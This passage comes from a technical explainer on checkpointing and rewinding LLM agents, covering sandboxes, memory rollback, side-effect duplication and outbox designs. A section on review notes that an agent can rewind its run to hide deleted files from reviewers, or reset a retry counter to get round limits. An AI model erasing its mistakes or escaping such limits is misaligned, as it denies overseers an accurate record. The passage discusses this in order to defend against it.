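| CRIU with file copies | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox, which saves a whole virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, which also saves a whole virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |

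DeltaBox saves while the agent is waiting for the model's response, so the 11 milliseconds cause no delay. Saving and restoring took 42% of the total time with E2B and 46% with CubeSandbox, but only 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. The agents in this test searched through many alternatives and went back to an earlier state about 28 times per task. Half a second makes no difference to a developer who rewinds a run twice a day.

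This speed requires extra memory, because every frozen copy keeps the data that the agent has since changed. Without a limit, memory use grew to 4.7 times its original level within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can discard old copies and restore from the CRIU backups instead, which takes about 9 milliseconds each time. It can also skip checkpoints for steps that only read files, which made up 77% of the checkpoints in one test. Crab, a separate system that Dong and colleagues consider complementary to DeltaBox, monitors the operating system to decide how much each checkpoint has to include.

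DeltaBox restores only the files in the task's own repository. If the agent changes a system setting elsewhere on the virtual machine, the change remains after the rewind.

### Copying a whole running sandbox

DeltaBox adds a module to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which many company computers don't allow. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox from Nvidia that needs no special permissions. It builds on gVisor, a Google program that imitates the Linux kernel inside an ordinary process. Because gVisor already keeps track of every program's memory, files and connections, TimeTravelContainer can fork all of them together, even for programs with many threads. The branches share memory in 4 KB blocks, and a branch gets its own copy of a block when it first writes to it.

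The tests used chip-design software, which can take minutes to load. For one chip design, saving a session of the program Innovus to disk and loading it in a new process took 86.5 seconds, and forking the session took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.0 seconds. Guo and colleagues did not time TimeTravelContainer against DeltaBox or other fast sandboxes, so the only speed comparison is with the software's own save function.

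After some editing, six separate copies of the smaller design used 27.9 GB of memory, while six forks used 12.2 GB. The saving shrinks as the branches diverge. With two edited copies of the larger design, forking saved 24%, below the range of 31% to 72% in the paper's abstract.

In another test, an agent's tool had to check ten candidate repairs to a chip layout. The usual method restarts the checking program for each candidate, which took 23.7 hours for the largest design. TimeTravelContainer started the program once and forked it for each candidate, which took 2.5 hours in total, nearly all of it for the single start-up. For seven small designs, forking was only about twice as fast. These times exclude the time taken by the language model.

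### What Claude Code's rewind leaves alone

Most developers who rewind a coding agent use a much simpler feature. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user can run `/rewind`, pick an earlier prompt, and restore the code, the conversation, or both.

Claude Code tracks only the changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools, not those made by shell commands. If Claude edits the list of libraries and then installs them with a shell command, a rewind restores the list but leaves the new libraries on the disk. A rewind also doesn't undo most edits by subagents (helper agents that Claude starts), most changes by the user or another session, or changes to files that are links to other files. The checkpoints contain files and messages, so a rewind doesn't return a running server to its earlier state. The toolkit for building other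 agents on Claude has a similar feature, which tracks only changes made with three editing tools, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*.

If the user restores only the conversation, the files keep edits that the transcript no longer records. The same situation hurt GPT-5.4 in the experiment by Zhuang and colleagues. Restoring only the conversation is still useful when the code is fine and the user wants to reword a request, but the agent should read the files again before it edits them. If the user restores only the code, the transcript describes edits that no longer exist.

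Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the last checkpoint. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

### Agents that choose their own restore point

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to go back, using two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier points in the run, with a summary of what happened after each. The other rewinds to the point the agent picks and requires a note to its earlier self about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the conversation and the files in the working folder, and adds the note to the conversation.

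The 82 tasks each have between 5 and 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, the test reports the first requirement it fails, and the agent can try again until it has failed the same one five times in a row. GPT-5.4's results depended heavily on what it restored:

| After a failed submission, the agent can | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Only carry on | 62.2% |
| Start from the beginning, with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% |
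| Rewind conversation and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| Rewind conversation and files, without a note | 51.2% |
| Rewind only the files, with a note | 65.9% |
| Rewind only the conversation, with a note | 43.9% |

An agent that rewound everything but kept no note did worse than one that never rewound. This makes sense because the model ran at temperature zero, so after a complete rewind it got almost the same prompt as before and would often have made the same mistake.

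In one task, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a folder that included six deliberately damaged files. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. The agent that carried on from there couldn't recreate the originals. The agent that started over got them back each time but lost its repairs to the library, and failed 26 times. The agent with AgentRewind returned to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs, and finished the task.

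The advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. AgentRewind completed 83.1% and carrying on completed 78.7%, a difference of four tasks. With the weaker GPT-5.4 mini on the original 82 tasks, AgentRewind completed 51.2% and starting over completed 43.1%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps or tokens and don't report the cost, so we can't tell whether the extra attempts were worth the money. The tests also showed the agent when its work was wrong and roughly why. A developer's own tests can give this feedback on code, but a refund verdict would get none until an employee looked at the case.

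### Which lessons survive a rewind?

A note kept through a rewind can reintroduce the problem the rewind was meant to solve. In the astronomy task, the note "this setting overwrites the damaged files" is true whichever point the agent returns to, but "the library repairs are finished" is true only if the agent returns to a point after the repairs. If it goes back further and keeps that note, it will skip repairs it needs to redo.

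Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built Shepherd, try to separate the two kinds of claim in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*. Their method, RIR, keeps a four-part memory outside the checkpoints: the goal of the task, facts about how the environment works, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an analysis of the latest failure. The memory leaves out the agent's current situation, which the agent has to take from the restored checkpoint. A language model sorts the claims, so a stale one can still end up in the memory.

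In RIR the agent can ask to go back, but a separate call to the model reviews the run and decides. Reviews also happen on a schedule, in case the agent doesn't notice that it is stuck. After each review that lets the run continue, the reviewer gives an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, and the next review comes after

L = L_min + (1 − ρ) × (L_max − L_min)

steps. With the default limits of 4 and 8, an urgency of 0.75 means another review in 5 steps.

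To choose a restore point, the model first picks the stretch of the run that probably caused the failure. RIR then looks within that stretch for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause. If the agent installed the wrong library at step 22, every later checkpoint includes that library, so RIR should return to the checkpoint just before step 22. Going back further would discard useful work.

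The tests covered household tasks and science experiments in simulated text worlds, and general questions that require tools. With three models, RIR's average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above that of the best competing method. RIR did worse than a competing method in one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. That method was Reflexion, which keeps lessons but never restores anything.

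On the science tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, RIR succeeded in 76.8% of cases. The success rate was 70.5% when lessons were kept without restoring the environment, and 69.4% when the environment was restored without keeping lessons. RIR needed about ten extra model calls per task and rewound roughly once. Some of the gain may come from tuning or chance, because a version that differed only in reviewing on a fixed schedule scored 69.0%, even though it reviewed and rewound more often.

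### Rewinding long-term memory

An agent's long-term memory carries over from one run to the next, so rewinding a run usually doesn't change it. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly records in long-term memory that a customer has moved to Boston. The agent will still read that note in its next run, even if someone rewinds the run in which it was written.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds version control to the memory of agents built with Google's ADK. It saves a copy of the user's whole memory at every write. The user can then ask in ordinary words to go back to an earlier version, such as the one before the note about Boston. ChronoMem searches short descriptions of the changes for the version that best matches the request and restores it.

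ChronoMem's weak point is its search for the right version. Its first choice was correct in 20.5% of requests on one benchmark and 33.4% on the other. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 39.4%, but its table has 33.4%.) The right version was among the top five candidates in 38.9% and 60.2% of requests, respectively.

Restoring a version still worked better than telling a model to ignore what it had learned later. On the first benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% on questions about the earlier state with ChronoMem, 28.9% when it searched the full memory for relevant passages, and 2.3% when it was only told to ignore later information. Su and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and current models would probably follow the instruction much better.

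After a rollback, ChronoMem deletes all later versions. Since it usually picks the wrong version to restore, an automatic rollback could destroy good memories. A safer design would show the user the top few candidates and keep the later versions. Even restoring the right version may undo too much, because removing the note about Boston also removes everything the agent has learned about that customer since. It's better to correct a single wrong fact than to roll back.

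### Keeping abandoned attempts for review

An agent that can rewind its own run can also remove its mistakes from view. If it deletes a customer's files and then rewinds to restore them, the transcript of its final attempt may look faultless, but the developer would still want to know that the agent might delete files.

The number of attempts matters too, as it does when a developer tries several edits until one works. If an automatic check wrongly accepts 5% of bad results, an agent that makes ten independent bad attempts has about a 40% chance of having at least one accepted. An employee who sees only the last attempt has no reason to suspect that it passed by luck.

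Systems differ in how much they keep of earlier attempts. AgentRewind starts a new log file after each rewind and records which run and step it continues from, so a reviewer can read the abandoned attempt in full. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's `/branch` command for trying a different approach while keeping the original session intact. Planarian attaches the outcomes of earlier attempts to each restore point. RIR's memory replaces the analysis of one failure with the next, so a reviewer with only that memory would see just the latest analysis. Su and colleagues list ChronoMem's lack of branching histories as a limitation.

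The agent's note is a poor substitute for the full log, because the agent wrote it to help with the next attempt and may have left out what a reviewer cares about. For each rewind, the record should include the whole abandoned branch, the restore point, the reason for the rewind and the note. The developer should store this record where the agent cannot write, since a coding agent with a command line could otherwise delete or alter it by accident.

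Limits on the agent need the same protection. Suppose the refund agent may pass through Decide only three times and keeps the count in its state data. A rewind also restores the old count, so the agent can keep trying forever. The counter must be stored where the agent can't rewind it.

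## What happens to payments, messages and approvals when an agent is rewound?

Suppose the shop has paid the $120 refund and emailed the customer when an employee notices that the agent looked up the wrong order. The employee rewinds the run to the checkpoint before Decide and corrects the order. The restored state data now disagrees with what has happened:

| | In the restored state data | In the world |
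|---|---|---|
| Payment | Not made yet | The customer has $120 |
| Email | Not sent yet | The customer has read it |
| Approval | Not given yet | An employee gave it, and the agent used it |

If the employee goes back only to the checkpoint before Pay, the approval is still in the state data and looks unused, so the agent can pay with it a second time.

### The output-commit problem

Researchers have studied this as the output-commit problem since the 1980s in distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. A system can restore its own saved state, but it can't take back output it has sent to a printer, a customer or another company's server. The standard solution is for the program to store enough information, before it releases any output, to get back to that same point after a crash. It then never has to continue as if it hadn't sent the output.

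This protects against crashes, but an employee who rewinds the refund agent wants it to take a different path. Given the corrected order, the agent may conclude that the shop owes nothing and email the customer to say so, even though the shop paid $120 an hour earlier.

### Why duplicate checks can miss the second request

An idempotency key, or reference number, prevents a second payment only if the agent sends the same key again. After a restore, a language model writes the request from scratch and may generate a different amount or a new key.

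*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number and completes the transfer, then crashes because another service returns a malformed response. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a different reference number. The bank treats the request as a new transfer, so Bob receives $1,000 in total. Both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records.

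Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checks reference numbers. All ten runs with a restore repeated the action, and none of the ten runs without one did. The test shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is, because it used one fairly small model and every restore went back to just before the irreversible step. Their conclusion that agents "inevitably" make different calls after a restore is too strong, since a reference number based on the refund case would stay the same.

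Stronger models may not solve the problem. The strongest models in Li's tests rarely repeated an action after a lost confirmation, because they checked first. But their transcripts still contained the first attempt. A rewind removes that record, so even a careful model has no particular reason to check.

A fixed reference number causes another problem if the decision changes. Suppose the corrected order justifies a refund of only $80, and the agent requests it with the same number it used for the $120 refund. Some banks would return the old result, and the agent might then record an $80 payment that never happened. Others would reject the request because the amount differs. Either way, the customer still has $40 too much.

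Zheng and colleagues also collected at least 45 reports of problems with side effects in 12 agent frameworks. Google's documentation for ADK warns that a rewind can't undo changes in outside systems. LangGraph repeats work when it resumes, and a maintainer acknowledged that its architecture makes this hard to fix. Some of the reports describe other faults, such as ordinary retries that repeat charges in the workflow tool n8n, so restores didn't cause all 45 problems.

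ACRFence, the proposed remedy, would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If only incidental details such as the reference number differed, ACRFence would return the recorded result without acting again. If the amount or recipient differed, it would block the call and require an explicit new branch. Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, and they note the comparing model could make mistakes. In the refund agent, ordinary code could compare the case number, amount and account instead. An explicit branch would show the conflict but wouldn't reverse the first payment.

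Searching for repeated calls also misses other kinds of harm. In the recorded runs that Trofimov and Novikov studied, a rule that looked for repeats found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all harm. The harm it missed included deleted data and wrong actions the agent took only once, such as ordering the wrong product.

People could also deliberately misuse an old approval that reappears after a rewind, so the service that accepts approvals should keep its own record of which ones are used up.

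### Approvals that outlive the checkpoint

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, work out what a runtime must keep when someone forks a run, restores a checkpoint or merges two branches. (Yusheng Zheng led both this paper and the one on ACRFence.)

In their example, an agent buys one laptop for a school. It reserves the budget, saves a checkpoint, and gets the school's approval for one purchase. It then chooses supplier R and authorises the payment. Later it restores the checkpoint to see what supplier L offers. The restored data contains neither the approval nor the payment, so a runtime that relied on this data might request a second approval from the school or pay L as well.

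Their runtime therefore keeps an append-only log of authorisations outside the checkpoints. The agent can't change the entries. When the restored agent reaches the approval step again, the runtime finds the existing approval and reuses it. It also finds the payment to R and blocks a payment to L, because the school's rules forbid paying both suppliers.

To do this, the runtime has to know which calls refer to the same action. The payments to L and R are two different actions, but a shipment from either supplier counts as the one shipment the school ordered. The runtime can't work this out from the wording of the calls, because two calls worded "approve purchase" may concern one laptop or two. Zheng and colleagues prove that a checker that doesn't know which calls refer to the same action will sometimes give the wrong answer, even if it has a complete list of the calls, actions and authorisations.

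The refund agent has the same weakness if it keeps the employee's approval only in its state data. The shop could store approvals in a separate table that a rewind doesn't change, with the case number, order number and amount for each. An approval to refund $120 for the boots would then not cover a $120 refund for the jacket in the same case, because the order numbers differ.

### Checking a fork before it happens

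Suppose the school has approved the purchase but the agent hasn't paid anyone yet. The agent asks to fork the run into one branch for each supplier. Let r stand for the budget reservation, a for the approval, p_L and p_R for the two payments, and s for the shipment. The log so far is r, a. The school's rules allow two complete purchases, and any run that has got partway through one of them:

r a p_L s

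r a p_R s

Both branches can still finish, so the runtime accepts the fork. If the rules excluded supplier R, the runtime would reject the whole fork instead of quietly dropping that branch, because the request was for a choice between two suppliers. For the same reason, the agent can't later remove R to simplify the workflow unless the school agrees. Every remaining step might obey the rules, but the school would have lost an option it still required.

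The checker works like this:

1. It lists every order of calls that would complete each required result, and marks each call as a new authorisation or the reuse of an old one.
2. It deletes the orders that would break the rules, given what is already in the log.
3. It deletes any order that passes through a dead end, which is a point where the workflow still allows some result but no surviving order leads to it.
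4. It repeats step 3 until nothing changes.

If any orders are left, the runtime accepts the request and then allows exactly those orders. Otherwise, it rejects the request and returns a proof that no set of rules could have made it safe. The answer applies only to the log the checker used, so if another tool call goes through in the meantime, the runtime has to check again before the fork takes effect.

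### Two safe plans with no safe combination

Step 3 matters because checking each plan separately isn't enough. In another example from the paper, a team can release software in two ways. In a normal release, it gets approval (y) and then deploys (x). In an emergency, it deploys first and then files a report (z). The rules allow yx and xz but not xy, so each plan is safe on its own.

Now suppose one workflow has to keep both plans available. If the runtime lets the agent deploy first, the normal plan can finish only as xy, which the rules forbid. If the runtime blocks an early deployment, the emergency plan can't finish. The checker starts with the permitted orders, yx and xz. It deletes xz because, after x, the workflow still allows the normal plan but no permitted order completes it. It then deletes yx because, at the start, the emergency plan no longer has an order left. No orders remain,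 so the checker rejects the workflow.

A deployment doesn't show which plan it belongs to. A developer could fix this by adding a first step that records the choice of plan. Once the agent has recorded "emergency", it can no longer follow the normal plan, so it is safe to deploy before filing the report.

### What the proofs cover

Zheng and colleagues checked the core of their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The Lean proofs show that the checker accepts a request exactly when a safe way to continue exists. They cover all six kinds of fork, restore and merge in the paper, and show that the guarantee still holds after any finite sequence of later calls. These proofs assume that the calls for each result have a fixed order. The appendix gives ordinary written proofs for calls with a partly free order and for the result about what information a checker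 needs.

The model assumes that every tool call passes through a trusted runtime, that the agent can't alter the runtime's records, that developers have registered the possible calls in advance, and that the school has written its rules correctly. A coding agent with a command line and a stored payment password would break the first assumption. The log also shows only what the runtime authorised, which may differ from what happened.

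The tests ran the checker without a live agent. The checker took at most 54 milliseconds for workflows with 2 to 128 possible results, but the number of possible orders can grow quickly. Six calls that can run in any order have 720 possible orders, which took about 50 milliseconds to check. Ten calls have 3.6 million, which would take over four minutes at the same rate.

### What each remedy needs from the outside service

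A checker can reject a dangerous rewind, but it can't repair what has already happened. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that reversing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. Developers have four main options:

| Remedy | What the service must provide | What remains |
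|---|---|---|
| Undo the action | A way to remove its effect | Whatever people did or read in the meantime |
| Compensate for it | A second action that offsets the first | Fees, delays and a record of both actions |
| Restore only to safe points | Nothing | The action itself, which the agent must work around |
| Hold the action back | Nothing until release | Nothing before release, everything after it |

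The first three deal with an action that has already happened, while the last delays it so that there is less to repair.

### Undo

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting an agent act first if someone can reverse its actions afterwards. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than the proposed action. Their system, GoEx, pairs each action with one that reverses it, such as deleting a Slack message the agent has just posted. Before deleting an email, the system could save a local copy to restore.

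The developer can supply these pairs or let a language model write them. GoEx records whether each reversal worked, so the model should be wrong at most once for each type of action. That is acceptable for a chat message, but one failed reversal of a large payment could do serious harm. A reversal also needs exact details, such as which message to delete. Even a successful deletion doesn't help if a colleague has already read the message.

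For databases, GoEx offers a stronger method. It can leave a transaction open until the user confirms it. Until then, the database guarantees that it can discard the changes, but other users may have to wait.

Patil and colleagues recognised that nobody can unsend an email once a short time has passed. For such actions they proposed limiting the damage instead, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. GoEx did this crudely, by giving the agent access to any service whose name appeared in the user's request. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements of how often undo worked.

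### Compensation

If nobody can remove an effect, a second action may offset it. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas, which divide a long task into steps T₁, T₂ and so on, each with a matching compensating action C₁, C₂ and so on. If T₄ fails, the system carries out C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of LLM agents. In its example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. They book the flight out, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and the flight home, in that order. If the Cologne hotel is full, SagaLLM cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight out, then replans the affected part of the trip. To do this, it must have saved the booking numbers, cancellation terms and deadlines, as well as which bookings depend on which.

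Chang and Geng describe the outcome as a return to the original state, but their plan includes cancellation fees. If the fees come to $200, the traveller has $4,800 left from the original $5,000. An agent that restored its checkpoint from before the bookings would plan the next trip with the full $5,000. After compensation, the agent needs both its old plan and an updated account of what has happened since, and no earlier checkpoint contains that account.

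Chang and Geng's experiments used four planning puzzles about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, with models from early 2025, and didn't test any of this on real bookings. In the wedding puzzle, Pat, a driver, reaches the airport at 12:40, and news of a traffic jam arrives at 1:00. DeepSeek R1 then produced a new plan in which Pat left for the airport at 1:05, despite having already arrived. SagaLLM tries to prevent this with a permanent log of completed actions that new plans have to respect. Current models would probably make this mistake less often, but they can't avoid it if a rewind has removed the record of the completed action from their data.

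Compensation can be unreliable for the refund agent. If it has paid the wrong customer, the compensating action is to ask for the money back, and that customer may refuse. It can follow a wrong email with a correction, but the customer may already have acted on the first one.

### Restore points chosen for safety

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves completed actions alone and chooses a restore point that fits them. Suppose one part of an agent checks three people's calendars and suggests meeting times, and the next part picks a time and sends invitations. The agent then discovers that one calendar was outdated. It can technically restore the first part and run it again, but the new list may not include the time in the invitations people have already received.

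DART is a recovery system for agents with explicit states. When a step fails, DART identifies the step's subtask and searches that subtask's checkpoints, starting with the latest. It accepts a checkpoint only if no finished later subtask has used the results that a restore would discard and the developer's rules allow rewinding past any side effects. If no checkpoint qualifies, DART blocks the restore and reruns the whole task.

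In one test, a scheduling agent failed while displaying a schedule it had already submitted. It could no longer go back to the start of that subtask, but DART had also saved a checkpoint just after the submission, so it repeated only one step. Across the scheduling cases of this type, DART recovered in about 1.1 seconds, compared with 34.7 seconds for running everything again. Results were similar for such cases in navigation and fault diagnosis.

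Yang and colleagues also built a comparison system on LangGraph's checkpoints. It failed in the scheduling cases where later work depended on earlier results, but it succeeded in comparable navigation cases. In a separate test, DART allowed 35 of 47 attempted restores and blocked the other 12. Automated checks found none of the 35 unsafe, but they were not independent because they were based on the researchers' own specifications. Even if the 35 were a random sample, the true rate of unsafe restores could be as high as 8%.

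DART needs the declared stages to identify where a subtask begins and ends and which results the next one uses. Zhuang and colleagues point out that this makes DART hard to apply to open-ended agents. A developer also has to review the boundaries and side effects of each subtask in advance.

DART reacts to visible failures such as errors and timeouts, so it would not detect that the refund agent had refunded the wrong order. Its fallback, running the whole task again, isn't always safe, although Yang and colleagues describe it as safe but wasteful. If the shop has already paid, the rerun reaches Pay again and needs its own protection against a second payment.

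### Holding the action back

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that delays an agent's actions until it has checked the task as a whole. The agent works on a private copy of its files, and messages, payments and other outside actions go into a list called the effect outbox. At the end, Cordon either applies the file changes and releases the actions, or discards both. Until then, rewinding is simple because nothing has left the system.

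Waiting also lets Cordon check the steps in combination. Suppose an agent reads error logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and writes a message to colleagues. Each step looks ordinary on its own, but Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can stop the message before anyone receives the key.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks, each with a planted risk. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the tasks around five types of risk that Cordon's rules cover, and they also built the stand-ins, so Cordon's perfect score is weak evidence of how it handles other risks. They also ran 15 trials that restored files after a scripted failure and checked whether the agent could continue. Cordon passed all 15, Git's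 basic restore command passed none, and a fuller reset and cleanup passed 12.

Each approval covers one action and one recipient for a limited time, so an old approval is much less useful after a rewind. When someone approved every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6.

Cordon can't take back an action once it has released it. If the system crashes while sending a payment, Cordon doesn't send it again unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it marks the case for review or compensation. Holding actions back also works poorly when the agent needs the service's reply to continue. For example, a travel-booking agent can't choose a hotel for a flight until it knows whether the airline has a seat.

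### A half-hour delay for the refund agent

Refunds suit this remedy because only Notify depends on the bank's reply, and the email can wait. The shop could change Pay to add an entry to an outbox instead of contacting the bank. The outbox is a table in the shop's database, outside the agent's checkpoints, and the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. Each entry would contain the case number, the order number, the amount, the account and the employee's approval if the refund needed one. Notify would add the customer's email to the same entry.

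Once an entry has waited 30 minutes, a separate program checks its amount and approval, changes its status from "waiting" to "sending", and sends the payment with the case number as the reference. When the bank confirms the payment, the program changes the status to "sent" and emails the customer.

If an employee wants to rewind a run to a point before Pay, the shop's software first looks at the outbox:

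| Status | What the software does |
|---|---|
| No entry | Rewinds the run |
| Waiting | Cancels the entry, then rewinds the run |
| Sending | Blocks the rewind until the bank reports the outcome |
| Sent | Blocks the rewind and opens a correction case |

Suppose the agent adds the $120 refund at 10:00, and at 10:10 the employee notices that the agent looked up the boots instead of the jacket. The software cancels the entry and returns the run to the checkpoint before Decide. With the corrected order, the agent decides on an $80 refund and adds a new entry. The bank never received the first request, so the case number is still unused there. The approval for $120 stays on record, marked as cancelled, and can't apply to the new refund.

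The employee might click "rewind" at 10:30, just as the release program starts. The cancellation and the release then both try to change the same payment entry, and the database must let only one succeed. If the cancellation comes first, the release program finds no waiting payment. If the release comes first, the software blocks the rewind.

The shop could also give developers a test version of the outbox that never releases anything. They could then fork old cases as often as they like without paying anyone.

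The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the employee discovers it at 11:00, the customer already has $120 and an email confirming it. The correction case starts with the payment and the email recorded in its state data, and the employee decides whether to ask for $40 back or let the customer keep it.

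## Do agents do better with fixed steps or a free loop?

An outbox protects the shop's money whether the refund agent follows declared stages or a free loop. Few experiments on strong models have tested whether the stages also help the agent get more cases right. Early results favoured fixed stages. In the closest comparison on recent models, the free loop did better, although rules that code can check still helped in some other tests.

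### What StateFlow gained in 2024

Wu and colleagues tested StateFlow on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which current models have long surpassed. In the main test, agents answered 1,034 questions by querying databases. They compared StateFlow with a plain loop, ReAct, whose prompt included four worked examples. They also wrote a refined ReAct prompt that tells the agent to follow roughly the same procedure as StateFlow and to look at the tables before writing a query.

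| | GPT-3.5: correct | GPT-3.5: cost | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | $17.70 | 60.2% | $147 |
| ReAct, refined prompt | 57.7% | $18.10 | 57.9% | $141 |
| StateFlow | 63.7% | $3.82 | 69.3% | $36 |

On GPT-3.5, the refined prompt alone improved results by 7 points, compared with 13 for StateFlow, so about half of StateFlow's gain came from a better procedure that a plain loop could also follow. On GPT-4, the refined prompt didn't help, and StateFlow still led ReAct by 9 points.

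Most of the saving came from StateFlow's shorter prompts. ReAct sent its whole prompt about 5.6 times per question, for a total of roughly 11,400 tokens, while StateFlow sent at most about 2,300 tokens of instructions, or a fifth as many. StateFlow's total cost was also between a fifth and a quarter of ReAct's. The saving would probably be smaller today, because providers can reuse their processing of text that repeats at the start of every request.

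Wu and colleagues then removed one state at a time, using GPT-3.5. The score fell to 62.3% without Verify, 58.8% without Error, and 57.8% without Observe, where the model looks at what the tables contain. The drop without Verify was 15 questions and could be due to chance. Without Observe, StateFlow did no better than the refined ReAct prompt, so its advantage depended on having the right states. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs designers who understand the task well.

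The gain was larger on ALFWorld, a text game with 134 household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it on a table. With GPT-3.5, StateFlow completed 83.3% of the tasks for $2.60, and ReAct completed 55.5% for $6.60. Here too, the designers built knowledge of the tasks into the machine, which takes different paths for different types of task once the agent has picked up the right object. Most of StateFlow's failures happened in the state for finding that object, where the model sometimes went back and forth between the same places. The declared transitions couldn't prevent this because it happened inside one state.

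### A machine designed by a model

A developer who doesn't know the task well could ask a model to design the machine. Zhang, Liu and Xiao (2025), in *MetaAgent*, describe a system that does this from a general description of a type of task, such as software development:

1. A designer model defines a small team of agents, each with a role and tools.
2. It writes the states. Each has an instruction, an agent to carry it out, and a list of agents that receive the result.
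3. It writes the conditions for each transition in ordinary language. During a run, another model call checks whether the agent's output meets one of them. If not, the agent gets feedback and tries again in the same state.
4. A model compares every pair of states and merges those whose agents have similar roles, until there is nothing left to merge.

The main tests used GPT-4o. In one, each system wrote five small programs, including a Snake game and a weather app, and each program had to pass four checks. MetaAgent's team passed 17 of the 20 checks. MetaGPT, a human-designed system whose agents work in a fixed order, passed 7. MetaAgent also used fewer tokens on its software tasks (47,752 compared with 60,237), even including the tokens used to design the state machine. On five machine-learning problems, it averaged 0.83, slightly below the 0.86 of a system that people had built for such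 problems.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the transitions back to earlier states, the share of software checks passed fell from 85% to 35%, the same as MetaGPT's. Without those transitions, a tester that found a bug could not return the program to the programmer. This is good evidence that agents need cycles. But a free loop also has cycles, since the model can go back to its code whenever a test fails, so the experiment doesn't show that cycles declared in a state machine work better than those in a free loop.

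MetaAgent's lead on creative writing and difficult science questions came from its tools, a search engine and a code interpreter. With them, it scored 0.86 on creative writing and 0.60 on the science questions. Without them, it scored 0.79 and 0.52, while the best competing methods, which had no such tools, scored 0.79 and 0.55.

### A comparison on strong models

*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct comparisons of a free loop and fixed steps on recent models. The task was to follow written directions through a simulated building. In the free loop, the model had one tool that returned a picture from a forward-facing camera and another that moved or turned the robot. The model decided when to look, move and stop. SmartWay and O2C-Nav, two existing workflows, were the fixed-step systems. In both, the program calls the model at set points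 and handles its answers in a set way.

The workflows also have an aid that the basic loop lacks, a trained program that suggests places to move to, called waypoints. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested another version of the loop, in which the model had to move by choosing among waypoints from the same predictor that SmartWay uses. These are the success rates on 100 routes:

| Model | Free loop | SmartWay | O2C-Nav | Free loop with waypoints |
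|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 49% | 54% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 57% | 45% | 58% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 59% | 72% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 65% | 69% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 62% | 62% | 81% |

Both workflows did slightly better than the basic loop with GPT-5.5, but much worse with the Claude models. The last column is the fairer comparison with SmartWay because both systems have the same predictor. In that column, the free loop beat both workflows with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5, so the workflows' small lead over the basic loop with that model probably came from the waypoints rather than the fixed steps.

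The systems also differ in their prompts and in how they handle the transcript, so fixed control may not explain the whole gap. A single run on 100 routes has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so the small differences in the table are unreliable. A wrong turn in a simulator does no lasting harm, so this test doesn't measure the risk of lasting harm, which matters most to the shop when it sends money.

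The effect of limiting a model's choices depended on the model. Requiring waypoints raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, from 5% to 43%. Claude Opus 5 stayed at about 70% under the same requirement but reached 78% when it could choose between waypoints and ordinary movement.

### Showing the agent its state or enforcing it

A refund agent has rules that the navigation task lacks, such as never paying the same refund twice. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), a different group from MetaAgent's, studied such rules in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* In their test, a user gives the agent a project plan, then asks for the steps out of order, cancels some, and mentions finished ones again. The agent must carry out each permitted step once and repeat a step only if the user tells it to. A run succeeds only if the agent gets everything right.

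They kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only how the agent learned where the project stood:

| What the agent gets | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Only the plan and the transcript | 38% |
| An accurate checklist on every turn | 55% |
| An instruction on every turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The instruction, plus a program that refuses forbidden steps | 98% |

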